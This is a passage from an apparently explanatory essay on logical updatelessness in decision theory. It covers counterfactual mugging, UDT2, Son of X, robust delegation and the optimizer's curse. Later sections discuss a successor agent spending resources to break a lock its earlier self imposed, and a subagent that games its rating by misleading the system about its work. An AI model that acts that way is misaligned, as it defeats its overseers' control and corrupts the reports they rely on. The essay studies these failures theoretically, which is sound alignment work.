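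Some decision theories handle all-upside cases but not mixed ones. Demski doubted that any natural theory would handle mixed cases but not all-upside ones. He suggested that the two types might need separate mechanisms, with strong guarantees for the first and a messier compromise for the second. He later reported that the distinction was still useful in his thinking but had not yet led to significant results, and that he did not know how to fit even the all-upside type neatly with logical induction.

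A commenter who wanted full updatelessness replied with the argument from self-modification, and concluded that there is no point in studying theories that a capable AI would soon abandon. Demski did not deny the argument's appeal, but answered that reflective stability and logical uncertainty might be incompatible. He said researchers might have to either find a stable agent that is not fully updateless, or give up on stability and look for another way to get what they wanted from it.

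Demski's main worry was how much mathematics the agent should know. It should be ignorant enough to pay Omega, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the game. Suppose the mugging depends on whether some large number is prime. Quick tests rule out many candidates and slower ones rule out more, but Demski saw no natural point at which the agent has used enough of them. In an extreme case, Omega might say that it would have paid if the second prime number were 4. A commenter at first thought an agent should pay here if Omega had been uncertain about the matter. Demski objected that the agent would be giving up real money for the sake of a world it had never thought likely, merely because Omega had, and the commenter came to agree. But Demski also allowed that paying even on an absurd statement could be part of a good overall policy if Omega picks its statements by a process equally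 likely to produce true ones.

Appel's later post *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* accepts the intuition that an agent should pay when the mugging depends on the trillionth digit of pi and refuse when it depends on the third. To separate such cases, it proposes letting the early self think about a question for a time proportional to the question's length. The trillionth digit then gets about 12 units of thought and the quadrillionth about 15, far too few to calculate either. The agent already remembers the third digit. If Omega bases a mugging on whether the number 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer as soon as it has read the question, and declines. If Omega spends months spelling out "the billionth digit" as one plus one plus one, the agent has months to compute the digit and should decline again. Appel argues that any agent needs at least this much time to understand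 the question, so it would be unreasonable to require the agent to know less.

The rule requires early beliefs that cover questions nobody has asked yet, which the logical inductors of the 2016 paper can't provide. On any given day they have considered only a limited number of sentences, and the probabilities they would give the rest may be worthless. They also can't price one sentence in isolation, because traders may base their orders for it on the price of any other, so all the prices have to be found together. Appel sketches a version in which a trader betting on a sentence may look only at prices, from that day or earlier, of sentences no longer than that one. Finding any single price then takes only a finite amount of work, and traders avoid overspending by keeping a separate budget for each sentence length. Appel did not consider this version final, and reported getting lost in technical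 details when trying to make a full decision theory built on it behave sensibly. But in this design the early self leaves its successor an algorithm to run on whatever question has come up, instead of a list of beliefs to look up.

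## Why choosing a policy becomes choosing a program

An agent that calculates for long enough will discover the digit Omega is using, even if it is only trying to rate its policies. Garrabrant proposed to prevent this by putting a fixed limit on computation for the part of the agent that chooses the policy. When that part reaches the limit, it has to choose using the beliefs it has at that point.

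### A chooser with a budget

Suppose the budget is a million steps. The chooser can then find the third digit of pi or multiply two ten-digit numbers, so it takes these facts into account. A million steps is far too few to compute the trillionth digit of pi, so the chooser treats even and odd as equally likely and favours paying in the mugging.

The agent may well calculate the trillionth digit later, when it has more time. Garrabrant counts the result as an observation, so it determines which of the policy's instructions applies but doesn't affect which policy the agent follows.

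This can be written as a small change to the usual formula. In McAllister's statement of UDT, the agent rates each input-output mapping $f$ by

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $E$ ranges over the possible courses of events, $U(E)$ is the utility of each, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to $E$ if the agent implements $f$. With a budget of $t$ steps, $M$ becomes $M_t$, the best estimate the agent can produce in that time. The inputs to $f$ now include the results of any computation that takes longer than $t$, as well as what the agent sees and hears.

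The budget makes the agent updateless about only some computations. Choosing a policy is itself a computation, so the choice must depend on some computations, and Garrabrant aimed only to keep that class small. The agent behaves like one that updates on facts in the class, so it refuses to pay if Omega bases the mugging on the third digit. Whether a fact falls in the class depends on how long it takes to compute. A universal inductor made no such distinction, so it already treated the trillionth digit as certain.

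### From a table to a program and back

A policy is usually written as a table of inputs and outputs. Suppose the agent expects that someone will either mug it over the trillionth digit or offer it an even bet on whether the digit is even or odd. Its best policy is then:

| Offer | Trillionth digit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Even | Pay 100 dollars |
| Bet | Even | Bet on even |
| Bet | Odd | Bet on odd |

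The table has no row for a mugging with an odd digit because Omega doesn't ask for anything in that case.

This table is easy to turn into a program. If Omega is asking for money, the program pays. Otherwise, it calculates the digit and bets accordingly. Any table can likewise be turned into a program that computes every result the table depends on, finds the matching row and returns the action in it.

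A program can also be converted into a policy. Suppose a program adds up the first trillion digits of pi, then bets on even if the sum is even and on odd if it is odd. The chooser can't predict what this program will do, since running it would take far more than a million steps. But finding the program's output is a hard computation with two possible results, and the matching table has one row for each. If the result is "bet on even", the agent bets on even, and if the result is "bet on odd", it bets on odd. This table returns its input unchanged, which mathematicians call the identity function. Garrabrant used the identity function to show that every program is also a policy.

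This second conversion is almost a trick, because the table it produces contains no information and everything of interest is in the choice of which computation to look at. But for a chooser with limited computing power, the two forms are very different to work with. A table covering the parities of 100 distant digits needs $2^{100}$ rows, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, while a program that bets on whichever parity is more common among them needs only a few lines. Whoever writes the table must also decide beforehand which computations matter, whereas a program can decide that as it runs.

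A weak agent will therefore choose a program. Garrabrant described logical updatelessness this way, as a severely limited agent choosing which computation it wants to run once it has more resources.

### Son of X

That description closely resembles the decision theory idea of "Son of X", the agent that an agent X would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own code.

The standard example is Son of CDT, the agent that results when an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) rewrites itself. Suppose a CDT agent knows on Monday that Omega will make a prediction on Tuesday and present the two boxes of Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. The agent rewrites itself on Monday to take only the opaque box, because the rewrite will affect the prediction. It would edit itself before a counterfactual mugging for the same reason. On Wednesday Son of CDT takes one box, whereas the original agent would have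 taken both.

Garrabrant found the notion unsatisfying for two reasons. It is opaque, because anyone who wants to know how Son of X behaves must first work out what X would write and then what the resulting agent would do, and they probably understand that agent much less well than they understand X. It is also unmotivated, because someone with good reasons to favour the new agent would name and describe it directly instead of defining it through a parent that doesn't want to stay as it is.

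Garrabrant argued that Son of X and logical updatelessness are the same thing in one common situation, where an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. Suppose the agent can do a million steps of calculation on Monday and vastly more on Friday. It spends Monday's steps deciding what program to run on Friday. The Friday agent runs that program and gives it the results of computations that the Monday agent couldn't do. The Friday agent is the logically updateless version of the Monday agent, because it follows the policy that the Monday agent rated best before knowing any of those results. It is also the Monday agent's Son, because it is the agent that the Monday agent chose to become.

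If this is right, a growing agent that can edit itself becomes updateless by making an ordinary decision about its own future, so nobody has to add updatelessness to it.

The argument requires the Monday agent's decision to remain binding on Friday. If the Friday agent could rewrite itself again using its own judgment, it might calculate the digit, see that paying costs 100 dollars, and delete the instruction to pay. A Monday agent that foresees this has a reason to write a program that won't reconsider.

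The agent must also choose for its whole future at once, and one later sceptic doubted that real agents can do that. The sceptic compared it to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules forbid it. The plan then gives no guidance, and the player never considered any of the several ways to extend it. A program always does something in such a case, even if it only stops with an error. The agent is responsible for what the program it chose does, though it may never have thought about that behavior.

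### The rule the chooser follows

Garrabrant's account does not specify whether the chooser compares programs causally, evidentially or in some other way, and the result depends on which it uses. Suppose a second Omega made its prediction on Sunday, the day before the rewrite. A causal chooser reasons that what it writes on Monday can't change what the Sunday Omega put in the opaque box, so its program takes one box from the Tuesday Omega and both boxes from the Sunday Omega. An evidential chooser treats writing a one-boxing program on Monday as good evidence that the Sunday Omega foresaw one-boxing, so its program takes one box from each Omega.

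Both programs can pay when Omega mugs the agent over a digit that the chooser couldn't compute, and both agents are logically updateless in Garrabrant's sense. Many decision theories therefore have a logically updateless version, which is the Son of that theory. Garrabrant noted that ordinary UDT leaves the same question open, and that people often assume the evidential answer.

### Dai's UDT2

Wei Dai responded that this was the "obvious" next step for updateless decision theory and he and others had made similar proposals before. He had sent his own version, UDT2, to a decision theory mailing list in January 2011. It began as an attempt to solve a problem with two agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

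In Dai's example, both players use UDT. Agent A must decide within $10^{100}$ steps, and agent B has far more. While B is working out the consequences of cooperating or defecting, it is likely to simulate A and prove what A will do. After that, A's move looks fixed to B, so B defects. Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem because B never set out to simulate A.

Dai thought that A should turn itself into a program K instead of choosing a move. K simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both of them turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B proves that A becomes K, it can also easily prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. Finding out what A does used to make B defect, but now it gives B a reason to cooperate.

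UDT2 generalises this with two changes to the earlier theory. The agent chooses among all the programs it could become, instead of among single outputs or input-output mappings. It must also consider the consequences of how long it spends deciding. Dai imagined a mathematical intuition that runs continuously, which the agent interrupts from time to time. At each interruption, the agent considers what would happen if it became program $T$ at that moment, for every possible $T$, and runs the best one. One option is to keep thinking until the next interruption.

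The same method handles the coordination problem that led Dai from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ. A UDT 1.1 agent solves this by ignoring its number until it has chosen a policy. A UDT2 agent can look at its number first and still turn itself into the program "return A if the number is 1, otherwise B". This works if it believes that its copy will probably adopt the same program. The reverse program would do equally well, so the copies also have to break that tie the same way.

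UDT2 chooses a program and a time to start running it, so its choice covers differences that the equivalence between tables and programs ignores. Two programs with the same table return the same actions, but they can differ in how long they take and how easy they are to predict. Dai showed in 2010 that such differences can decide the outcome. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the agent for $10^{100}$ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has announced that choice by then. The real agent has $10^{200}$ steps available, but if it uses them all, it will find the opaque box empty even if it takes only that box. In another variant, Omega puts a million dollars in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent then needs to be hard to predict, and which box it picks hardly matters.

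Dai believed that UDT2 solves both variants but did not give the details, and later said he was not very happy with it. UDT2 lets the agent weigh whether further thought is worthwhile, whereas Garrabrant's chooser has a limit on its thinking set from outside. Dai's main concern about both approaches was how much thinking to allow, since too little gives unreliable probabilities and too much reveals facts that the agent would have done better not to use.

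Another commenter suggested restricting the programs available. The future agent would be limited, but it could ask a powerful "oracle" about each possible policy. The commenter feared that without some such limit, agents might lock one another into blackmail that harms all of them. Dai doubted that the restriction would accomplish much, because even a limited agent can take the action "build this other agent and give it my resources", and the other agent needn't respect the limit. The commenter replied that agents have limited time to decide, but conceded that the rule might have to be so harsh that all the later agents together would lack the computing time to simulate even the first agent's oracle. Dai's point seems correct as far as it goes, since once an agent can build things, its permitted actions include creating a great many programs.

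### Trusting the agent to choose its replacement

One commenter questioned whether Son of X raises any special problem. The commenter argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X, and that if we don't, we are in trouble whether or not it rewrites itself. The commenter agreed that theorists should study X directly rather than Son of X, but saw no reason why this would make X dangerous to build.

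*Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* takes a similar view. It accepts that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions and that an agent cannot easily trust that everything it believes is true. But an agent without any trust in its own reasoning would have no clear reason even to value its own continued existence, so the difficulty isn't specific to an agent rewriting itself. The essay argues that a reasoner of human ability would likely handle self-improvement correctly, as it would other decisions under logical uncertainty. It concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and can probably leave it to such a system safely.

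Garrabrant's argument partly supports this objection, since it also treats the choice of a successor's program as an ordinary decision by X. The objection's weak point is that "trusting X's decisions" may not cover every kind of decision. A firm might trust a new employee to choose suppliers but not to write rules that the firm can never change. X might likewise choose well when it can check the consequences, but badly when choosing a program that will run with far more computing power than X has. The commenter accepted that an AI would do somewhat worse if it had a poor decision theory or a prior that already contains too many logical facts. The harm would be greater if the program it writes is permanent.

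### Counterfactuals the agent has already dropped

In a second objection, a commenter accepted that an agent can preserve its values by modifying itself, but questioned which values it would preserve. According to the commenter, updateless decision theory is meant to solve two separate problems: coordinating the agent's different instances, and stopping the agent from losing interest in a possibility as soon as an observation rules it out. An agent that expects an observation can deal with the second problem by rewriting itself beforehand. But the rewrite can only protect possibilities the agent still cares about when it makes the change, and the commenter found it even less clear how self-modification would deal with uncertainty about computations.

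Suppose the agent calculates the trillionth digit of pi at noon, finds that it is even, and rewrites itself at one o'clock. It has no reason to include an instruction to pay in a mugging over that digit, since it believes the instruction can only lose 100 dollars. It may include one for the quadrillionth digit, which it hasn't calculated. If it had rewritten itself at eleven, it would have included both.

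This is consistent with Garrabrant's claim, which was only that the later agent is updateless relative to the earlier one. But it means that rewriting itself can't make an agent updateless about anything it already knew. What an artificial agent knows when it first chooses a program depends on what its designers had it compute before then.

The commenter wanted to address this by stating an agent's values in a form that already covers counterfactuals and limited computation. The agent's instances in different worlds and at different times would then share only those values. Their decision procedures could differ, and they would cooperate as unrelated agents do. In the commenter's view, relying on UDT for coordination is like getting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by making the players identical, but instances with different computing power are not identical.

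Such values would have to make sense even to an instance that doesn't know the physical laws of its own world. They would also have to keep every instance concerned about all the other situations. The commenter thought each requirement was fairly easy to meet alone, but was "utterly confused" about how to meet both. Dai also questioned the premise that unrelated agents can cooperate so widely. He thought they might be able to, but did not see how anyone knew it.

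## The argument that a logically updateless agent must delegate to a stronger one

Garrabrant's chooser has a small computing budget, but the program it picks will run with a much larger one. In his October 2017 post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, he argued that this gap makes logical updatelessness hard. The post puts the chooser in the same position as a person who builds an AI more capable than they are. Both start in control because they design the more powerful agent, but they may struggle to stay in control once that agent is running. Robust delegation is Garrabrant's name for the general problem of how a limited agent can get a more capable agent to act reliably on its behalf.

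His argument that logical updatelessness is a case of this problem has five steps:

1. A reflectively stable agent never has a conflict between what its past self wants and what its future self wants.
2. An agent can avoid such conflicts only if a single agent stays at the centre of control the whole time. This centre has to be simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the latest self must still be following it.
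3. If the agent only ever learns empirical facts, its first self can be that centre. It chooses a policy, and the later selves follow the policy without thinking.
4. If the agent also learns logical facts, its later selves are smarter than its first self. The first self can't hold a policy that covers everything they might work out, so it chooses a complicated program for them to run.
5. The first self therefore gives control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand.

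If this is right, better early probabilities for mathematical statements would not be enough to solve the problem, because the first self would still have to direct a successor that can outthink it.

The opening step is close to the definition of reflective stability, since a Monday agent that objected to what the Friday agent was going to do would have a reason to rewrite the Friday agent. Limited agents are especially prone to such conflicts. According to *Embedded Agency*, the usual defence of Bayesian updating amounts to saying that only Bayesian updating keeps an agent's Monday actions from working slightly against its Tuesday actions, and limited agents can't update that way. Even an ideal Bayesian agent would want to rewrite itself before a counterfactual mugging. Garrabrant says that updatelessness is basically the only known way to make an agent reflectively stable.

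### From subagent alignment to robust delegation

Garrabrant dropped the name "subagent alignment" in an edit to the post and didn't say why, but how he organised related research suggests a reason. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's annual report, *2017 in review* (2018), he divided the institute's theoretical agenda that year into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Subsystem alignment is about conflict among an agent's parts. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent that only wants to make money, and the sub-agent suggests plans that would make money by destroying the world.

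The old name fits that problem better than it fits Garrabrant's argument. "Subagent" suggests a smaller helper working under the main agent, but Garrabrant was worried about a more powerful successor that takes over from the main agent.

Garrabrant names three other problems in robust delegation:

- Corrigibility is the problem of getting a more capable agent to accept changes to itself, or even help with them, when it has reasons to resist.
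- Value learning is the more capable agent's task of finding out what a less intelligent and sometimes inconsistent agent wants.
- Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer enough information about how a system chose its action to judge that action properly.

### How large a policy has to be

Suppose an agent will receive 40 yes-or-no observations and then act. The observations can turn out in $2^{40}$ ways, so a table that covers them all needs about 1.1 trillion entries. A computer that writes a billion entries a second would finish in about 18 minutes. With 80 observations, it would need about 38 million years.

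Choosing the table is even harder in problems like counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to compare whole tables. With two actions available after each set of 40 observations, there are $2^{2^{40}}$ possible tables, a number with about 331 billion digits. *Embedded Agency* objects more generally that the space of reactions to observations is much larger than the space of actions, yet updateless decision theory requires the agent's smaller, earlier self to search that larger space.

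But this count doesn't depend on whether the observations are logical. Forty readings from a sensor that reports only "rain" or "no rain" need as many entries as the parities of forty digits of pi, and an agent with limited computing power can't write out a large empirical policy either. Garrabrant's claim that empirical updatelessness is easy holds for models in which the agent is logically omniscient and the size of a table doesn't matter. This leaves open whether empirical and logical updatelessness still differ in difficulty once the agent is no longer omniscient.

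A remaining difference is what the later self must be able to do. For the rain sensor, the first self can replace the table with an instruction to wait for the readings and work out which response looks best from the original prior. If each set of readings can be handled separately, the first self could already work out the response to any given set. The later self needs the readings but no extra ability, and the first self can try a few sets to see whether it likes the results.

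For forty distant digits of pi, the first self can write any single entry just as easily, such as "if this digit is even, bet on even". But it can't calculate the digits, so it has to rely on the later self to do that. In less tidy problems, it also has to rely on the later self to decide which calculations are worth doing.

The possibilities also differ. Any of the 1.1 trillion sets of rain readings might occur, and a model of the weather can give each a probability. Only one set of parities is consistent with arithmetic, and the first self has to spread its probabilities over all the sets without knowing which one.

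These differences only partly match the distinction between empirical and logical facts. A chess player sees the position on the board but has to calculate the best reply. A first self that is bad at chess can't fill in the right entry for a difficult position, even though the input is purely sensory. Its later self might, with more time to think. For an agent with limited computing power, many hard empirical problems therefore contain logical problems.

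The real contrast seems to be between agents that improve and agents that start out as capable as they will ever be. Garrabrant describes the agents in the simple models as the second kind. The objection therefore broadens his conclusion to any agent that gets better at thinking, which will have to delegate to a stronger self even if it only ever wants to respond to what it sees.

### Whether one self has to stay in control

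Garrabrant gives little argument for his claim that a stable agent needs a single centre of control. People who share a goal often work together without a boss, and perhaps an agent's selves could too. Nesov has defended a view of this kind, in which the selves are separate agents who share values and reach agreements. He compares this to acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate or affect one another cooperate by reasoning about what the others would do.

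His example involves the 100th digit of pi. Agent O has calculated the digit and knows that it is odd, while agent U hasn't calculated it. Agent E is a hypothetical agent that knows the digit is even. O might dismiss E, since no sane agent could know something false, but U can't, because as far as U can tell the digit may well be even. If O cares about its agreement with U, it has to give E's interests some weight for U's sake. O may then give something up for E, as an updateless agent would, although no earlier self has ordered it to.

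Nesov prefers many small agreements to one global policy "of mysterious origin". Each agreement would bind only the selves that join it. His proposal seems attractive for a limited agent, because no self would have to plan for every situation the others might face.

But sharing values does not guarantee that the selves will cooperate well. The two selves in the red and green button problem wanted the same money, and both could still press red because each expected the other to. The LessWrong post *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* describes how a similar failure can occur over a long series of choices. One of its characters, Dean, wants to be hard-working and stays up late to work. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would use the rest to work hard.

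The post models such selves as players in a game who share a reward but not a plan. Suppose a new self chooses each day whether to earn 0, 1 or 2 points. Each self wants to maximise the total from its own day onward, with each day's points worth 90 percent as much as those of the day before. The selves expect one another to choose 1 as long as everyone so far has chosen 1, and to choose 0 forever once anyone has done anything else. A self that chooses 1 expects a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, while a self that chooses 2 expects 2 points and then nothing. Every self therefore chooses 1, as the others expected, but they would have earned 20 if they had all chosen 2.

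This pattern depends on a threat that the selves might not carry out. Once someone has broken the rule, a self that expects only zeros afterwards would do better to take 2 points today. The post acknowledges this weakness in its example and suggests that the threat is credible only if extreme distrust is part of how the agent sees itself.

The post proposes a shared identity as the remedy. A recovering alcoholic usually stays sober because being sober has become part of who she is and she expects her later selves to respect that, rather than by calculating how one drink would change her predictions about herself. The post conjectures, without proving it, that for some kinds of agent a shared identity could replace all the reasoning about what other selves will do.

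Nesov suggests that two parties could each build a small program to run inside them and act for both. He thinks work on logical updatelessness should deal with the consequences of keeping such subagents small, instead of giving them special powers. He admits that it is hard to show that these arrangements would lead to anything desirable, except in a few cases where there is a mathematical proof of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

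In a discussion with Nesov, another participant warned that having many centres of control makes an agent easier to exploit. If an agent honours every commitment that any of its past selves would have made, an exploiter can target whichever past self was easiest to fool. Nesov replied that updateless decision theory doesn't work this way, because a single idealised past self chooses the entire policy at once.

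The same participant suggested that the centre could be someone other than a past self, such as the Buddha. An agent could keep whatever commitments the Buddha would have made for it, and strangers might find it easier to agree on the Buddha than on one another's past selves. However, the agent's copies are less likely to think of the Buddha than of their shared past, and the Buddha might sometimes favour his own interests over the agent's.

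In all these alternatives, the selves still follow something they share, whether an agreement, an identity, a small program or an imagined adviser. Garrabrant's second step looks too strong as he states it, because there could be several centres of control, each covering only some decisions. But a weaker version still holds, in which whatever the selves share must be simple enough for the weakest to use, and the strongest must use its abilities in service of what they share. Each agreement between a weak self and a strong one then involves a smaller delegation problem.

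### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The final step is that the first self doesn't understand the agent it hands control to. This is false if understanding a program only means knowing what it is for and how it works. In that sense, the first self understands the short program that pays in a mugging and otherwise calculates the trillionth digit of pi and bets on its parity, even though it can't predict the bet.

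*Embedded Agency* describes a similar kind of trust in a driver in an unfamiliar city, who may plan the route in advance but doesn't plan every step, and trusts their future self to work out the rest. Vingean reflection is the general requirement that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without predicting exactly what that self will do. Demski and colleagues likewise hold that trust has to come from abstract reasoning about the successor's properties, since a powerful agent can't realistically settle all its future choices in one calculation.

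A commenter under Garrabrant's post asked whether it matters if the weak agent understands the process that makes the other agent powerful. The commenter defined understanding as being able to check certain relevant facts about the process without being able to predict its exact output. According to the reply, transparency and informed oversight require some understanding, while other approaches treat the powerful agent as a black box.

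Logical inductors are an example of a process that a person can understand in the commenter's sense. Garrabrant and colleagues proved their results about an inductor's prices without predicting the prices on any particular day. But those proofs concern the inductor's beliefs, and don't establish that an agent acting on them will do what an earlier agent wanted.

A method that works for informed oversight may also fail to help the Monday agent because of the difference in power. Informed oversight assumes that the supervised system is less powerful than its overseer, though not exponentially less. The Monday agent has to direct something with vastly more computing power than its own.

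Delegation can be rational even if the principal has no idea which action the agent will take. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely states of the world, $a$ and $b$. One option gains 1 in state $a$ and loses 1 in state $b$, and the other does the reverse, so the principal assigns each an expected value of 0. The agent has the same values but better information, and assigns probability 0.8 to $a$ when $a$ is true and 0.9 to $b$ when $b$ is true. It therefore picks the better option in either state, and a principal that delegates is sure to gain 1.

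Herrmann and his co-authors also use an earlier theorem about when a principal should let an agent with the same values make any decision whatever. It should do so exactly when it "totally trusts" the agent, which means that

$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$. Here $E_\pi$ is the principal's expectation and $E$ is the agent's. In words, if the principal learns that the agent expects at least $t$, the principal will expect at least $t$ as well.

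The Monday agent does not meet this condition, even if it knows that the Friday agent will calculate the trillionth digit of pi correctly and will care about the same dollars. With that knowledge, it should trust everything the Friday agent believes about the digit. But it still expects 4,950 dollars more from ordering the Friday agent to pay Omega than from leaving that agent free to calculate the digit and refuse.

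The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each option has a fixed payoff in each state of the world. In the mugging, the agent's payoff when the digit is odd depends on what it would have done if the digit were even. So the Monday agent may trust the Friday agent's beliefs completely, share its goals, and still need to bind it. Updatelessness would require some control over the successor even if the first self understood it perfectly, although Garrabrant attributes the difficulty to the first self's lack of understanding.

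The first self can handle a mugging it foresees with one line of code, but situations it doesn't foresee are harder. To benefit from its later abilities, it needs a program that can recognise new situations and search for good responses, and it wants that search to keep serving its original judgment. A narrow program would be easier to understand but would waste most of the extra computing power. The argument's final step is most convincing for an agent unwilling to accept that waste.

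Delegation by such an agent also requires a lot of trust. When a principal and an agent may have different values, Herrmann and colleagues find that the principal should hand over every kind of decision only if it would agree with the agent's preferences once it learned what the agent believes and wants. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be worthwhile even when their values are fairly different, if the agent is sufficiently better informed or has better options. A first self that chooses one program for its whole future is much closer to handing over everything. The model also assumes that both parties are ideal Bayesian reasoners, which the first self is not, so its position is probably harder.

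### Delegating to oneself and to someone else

*Embedded Agency* describes robust delegation as difficult for both parties. The first agent has to judge whether something much more intelligent than itself is reliable. The successor has to serve goals that it may see are inconsistent, in situations the first agent couldn't understand. The paper compares the successor to someone trying to help a toddler, who may seem too irrational to have any goal, or may seem to want almost anything if the helper asks the right questions. Royal families face a related problem when they try to secure a good heir, as do founders who want their organisations to keep their purpose.

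*Embedded Agency* lists logical updatelessness as part of decision theory and raises the trouble with searching for policies as part of robust delegation, but it doesn't treat the two areas as separate problems. It also draws no deep distinction between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals stable over time, because an agent's future self is just another part of the world that the agent has to deal with.

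That seems right in general, but the Monday agent differs from a human designer in two practical ways. First, its goals may be easier to pass on. If it has an explicit utility function, it can copy that function into the Friday agent, whereas people can't write down exactly what they value. Second, a human designer may still be there to supervise the AI, as methods for corrigibility and informed oversight require. By Friday, the Monday agent has become the Friday agent, so there is no separate overseer to notice that the program has misread its instructions. The Monday agent therefore has to build in whatever safeguards it wants before the program starts.

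## How the chosen program's goals can diverge from the chooser's

The Monday agent wants the Friday agent to act on its behalf, and this can go wrong in at least four ways. The Friday agent may find the digit and reconsider the policy. The Monday agent may have overrated the program it chose. If it found the program by searching through many candidates, that program may pursue its own aim. Or the Friday agent may faithfully carry out a policy that looked good only because the Monday agent knew so little mathematics.

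*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* describes a conflict between past and future selves, but it doesn't distinguish a conflict of goals from one in which the selves share goals and act on different beliefs.

### Different goals and different beliefs

Suppose two friends walking to the station disagree about how fast to go. A timetable will settle the matter if both want to catch the train and only differ about when it leaves, but not if one of them would rather miss it.

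In an expected utility calculation, the friends with different departure times have different probabilities $p$, while the friend who would rather miss the train has a different utility function $u$. To find out which kind of disagreement two agents have, one can give the first agent the second's probabilities without changing its utility function. If they then make the same choice, they disagreed only about the facts.

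Their choices alone may not reveal this, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility. Take an agent that is 99.9 percent sure the digit in a counterlogical mugging is even, but values a dollar 999 times as much if the digit is odd. It rates paying at

$$0.001 \times 999 \times 10{,}000 \;-\; 0.999 \times 100 \approx 9{,}890.$$

An agent with ordinary values and even odds assigns paying a value of 4,950. The first agent's values are about twice as large for every option, so both agents rank the options in the same order.

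This equivalence ends when the agent proves that the digit is even. The odd case then has probability zero, so valuing that case more, by any finite amount, won't make the agent pay. A designer therefore can't make a fully informed successor pay by adjusting its values if the successor chooses by its current probabilities.

### A successor that decides again

When a Friday agent calculates the trillionth digit of pi, finds that it is even and refuses to pay Omega, it still values dollars the same way the Monday agent does. It would pay if it used the Monday agent's 50/50 odds for the digit. The two agents therefore disagree only about which beliefs should guide the choice.

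Both Garrabrant's post and Slepnev's argument for paying rely on a conflict between selves. Neither describes this conflict as a disagreement about beliefs, but in the mugging, the payoffs directly imply that it is one.

The divergence is fairly limited. The Friday agent still wants the dollars the Monday agent wants, and it will bet correctly on the digit if given the chance. It fails the Monday agent only when a payoff depends on what it would have done if the digit had been different. With more computing power, it will find more digits and so refuse more counterfactual muggings, but it won't become hostile.

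Even so, two selves with the same goals can work against each other. If the mugging is certain to happen, the Monday agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a lock that forces its successor to pay. If the Friday agent decides using its own beliefs, it should be willing to spend up to $100 to break the lock.

### An overrated program

A lock on the Friday agent helps only if the Monday agent has chosen a good program. The Monday agent usually can't run the candidates to the end, so it has to estimate how good each one is and choose the highest-rated.

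Suppose there are 100 equally valuable programs, and the Monday agent estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the program with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest upward error, so it overestimates that program's value by about 2.5 on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 programs and about 3.9 with 10,000.

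Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but players chosen this way will predictably be worse than the general trend suggests.

When all the programs are equally good, the curse only causes disappointment. It leads to worse choices when some programs are harder to judge than others. Suppose 50 short programs are each worth 1, and the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 50 programs are long and worth nothing, and the errors in its estimates of those have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.2 among the short programs and about 2.2 among the long ones. The agent will choose a worthless program more than 99 percent of the time, largely because it judges the long programs so poorly.

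An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can correct for this. If it also knows that the programs' values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it can use Bayesian reasoning to move each estimate toward 0.5, with noisier estimates moving further. The estimate for the best long program drops to about 0.85 and the estimate for the best short one stays near 1.2, so the agent now chooses correctly.

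*Embedded Agency* recommends this correction in principle, but notes that it is often too hard to compute and can be trusted only if the agent's prior gives some weight to the truth. A weak early self would struggle both to compute the correction and to have such a prior. The paper also doubts that any prior can anticipate the problems with a proposal that a powerful search has optimised to look good to that prior.

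Another safeguard is quantilization, a way of optimising less hard. The agent starts with a distribution of options that it trusts on average, then picks at random from, for example, the 1 percent it rates highest. If its estimates across the whole distribution are too high by 0.01 on average, in the worst case all of that error is in the top 1 percent, where it averages 1. This limits how much the agent can expect to overrate its choice, even if it doesn't know which estimates are wrong.

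But according to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that uses quantilization has no special reason to preserve the method when it improves itself or builds another agent. So the Monday agent might choose cautiously and still hand over to a program that optimises as hard as it can.

The literature supports most of this route to divergence. *Embedded Agency* discusses the curse as a problem for anyone who builds a more capable successor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that early beliefs could systematically overrate the chosen policy, though traders in a logical inductor can then profit by betting against the top-rated policies, which limits the error. The numbers above, and the extra danger from programs that are hard to judge, are inferences from the general principle.

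The overrated program may have the same goals as the Monday agent but be bad at achieving them, in which case the Monday agent made a factual mistake. Or it may have been built around a slightly different goal, which the Monday agent couldn't distinguish from its own using rough estimates.

### A program found by search

In its account of subsystem alignment, *Embedded Agency* gives three reasons why an agent might end up with parts that work against it. The most benign is that the agent has to split a big task into smaller ones. An agent that builds houses may need a part that deals with stairs, but that part should care about stairs only as parts of a house.

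The second reason is that it is hard to give a part a simpler goal that still serves the goal of the whole system. Passing on the entire goal would put a second house-building agent inside the first. But if the part is given an easier goal, such as getting a good rating from the rest of the system, it can achieve that by convincing the system that the stairs are good, whether or not they are.

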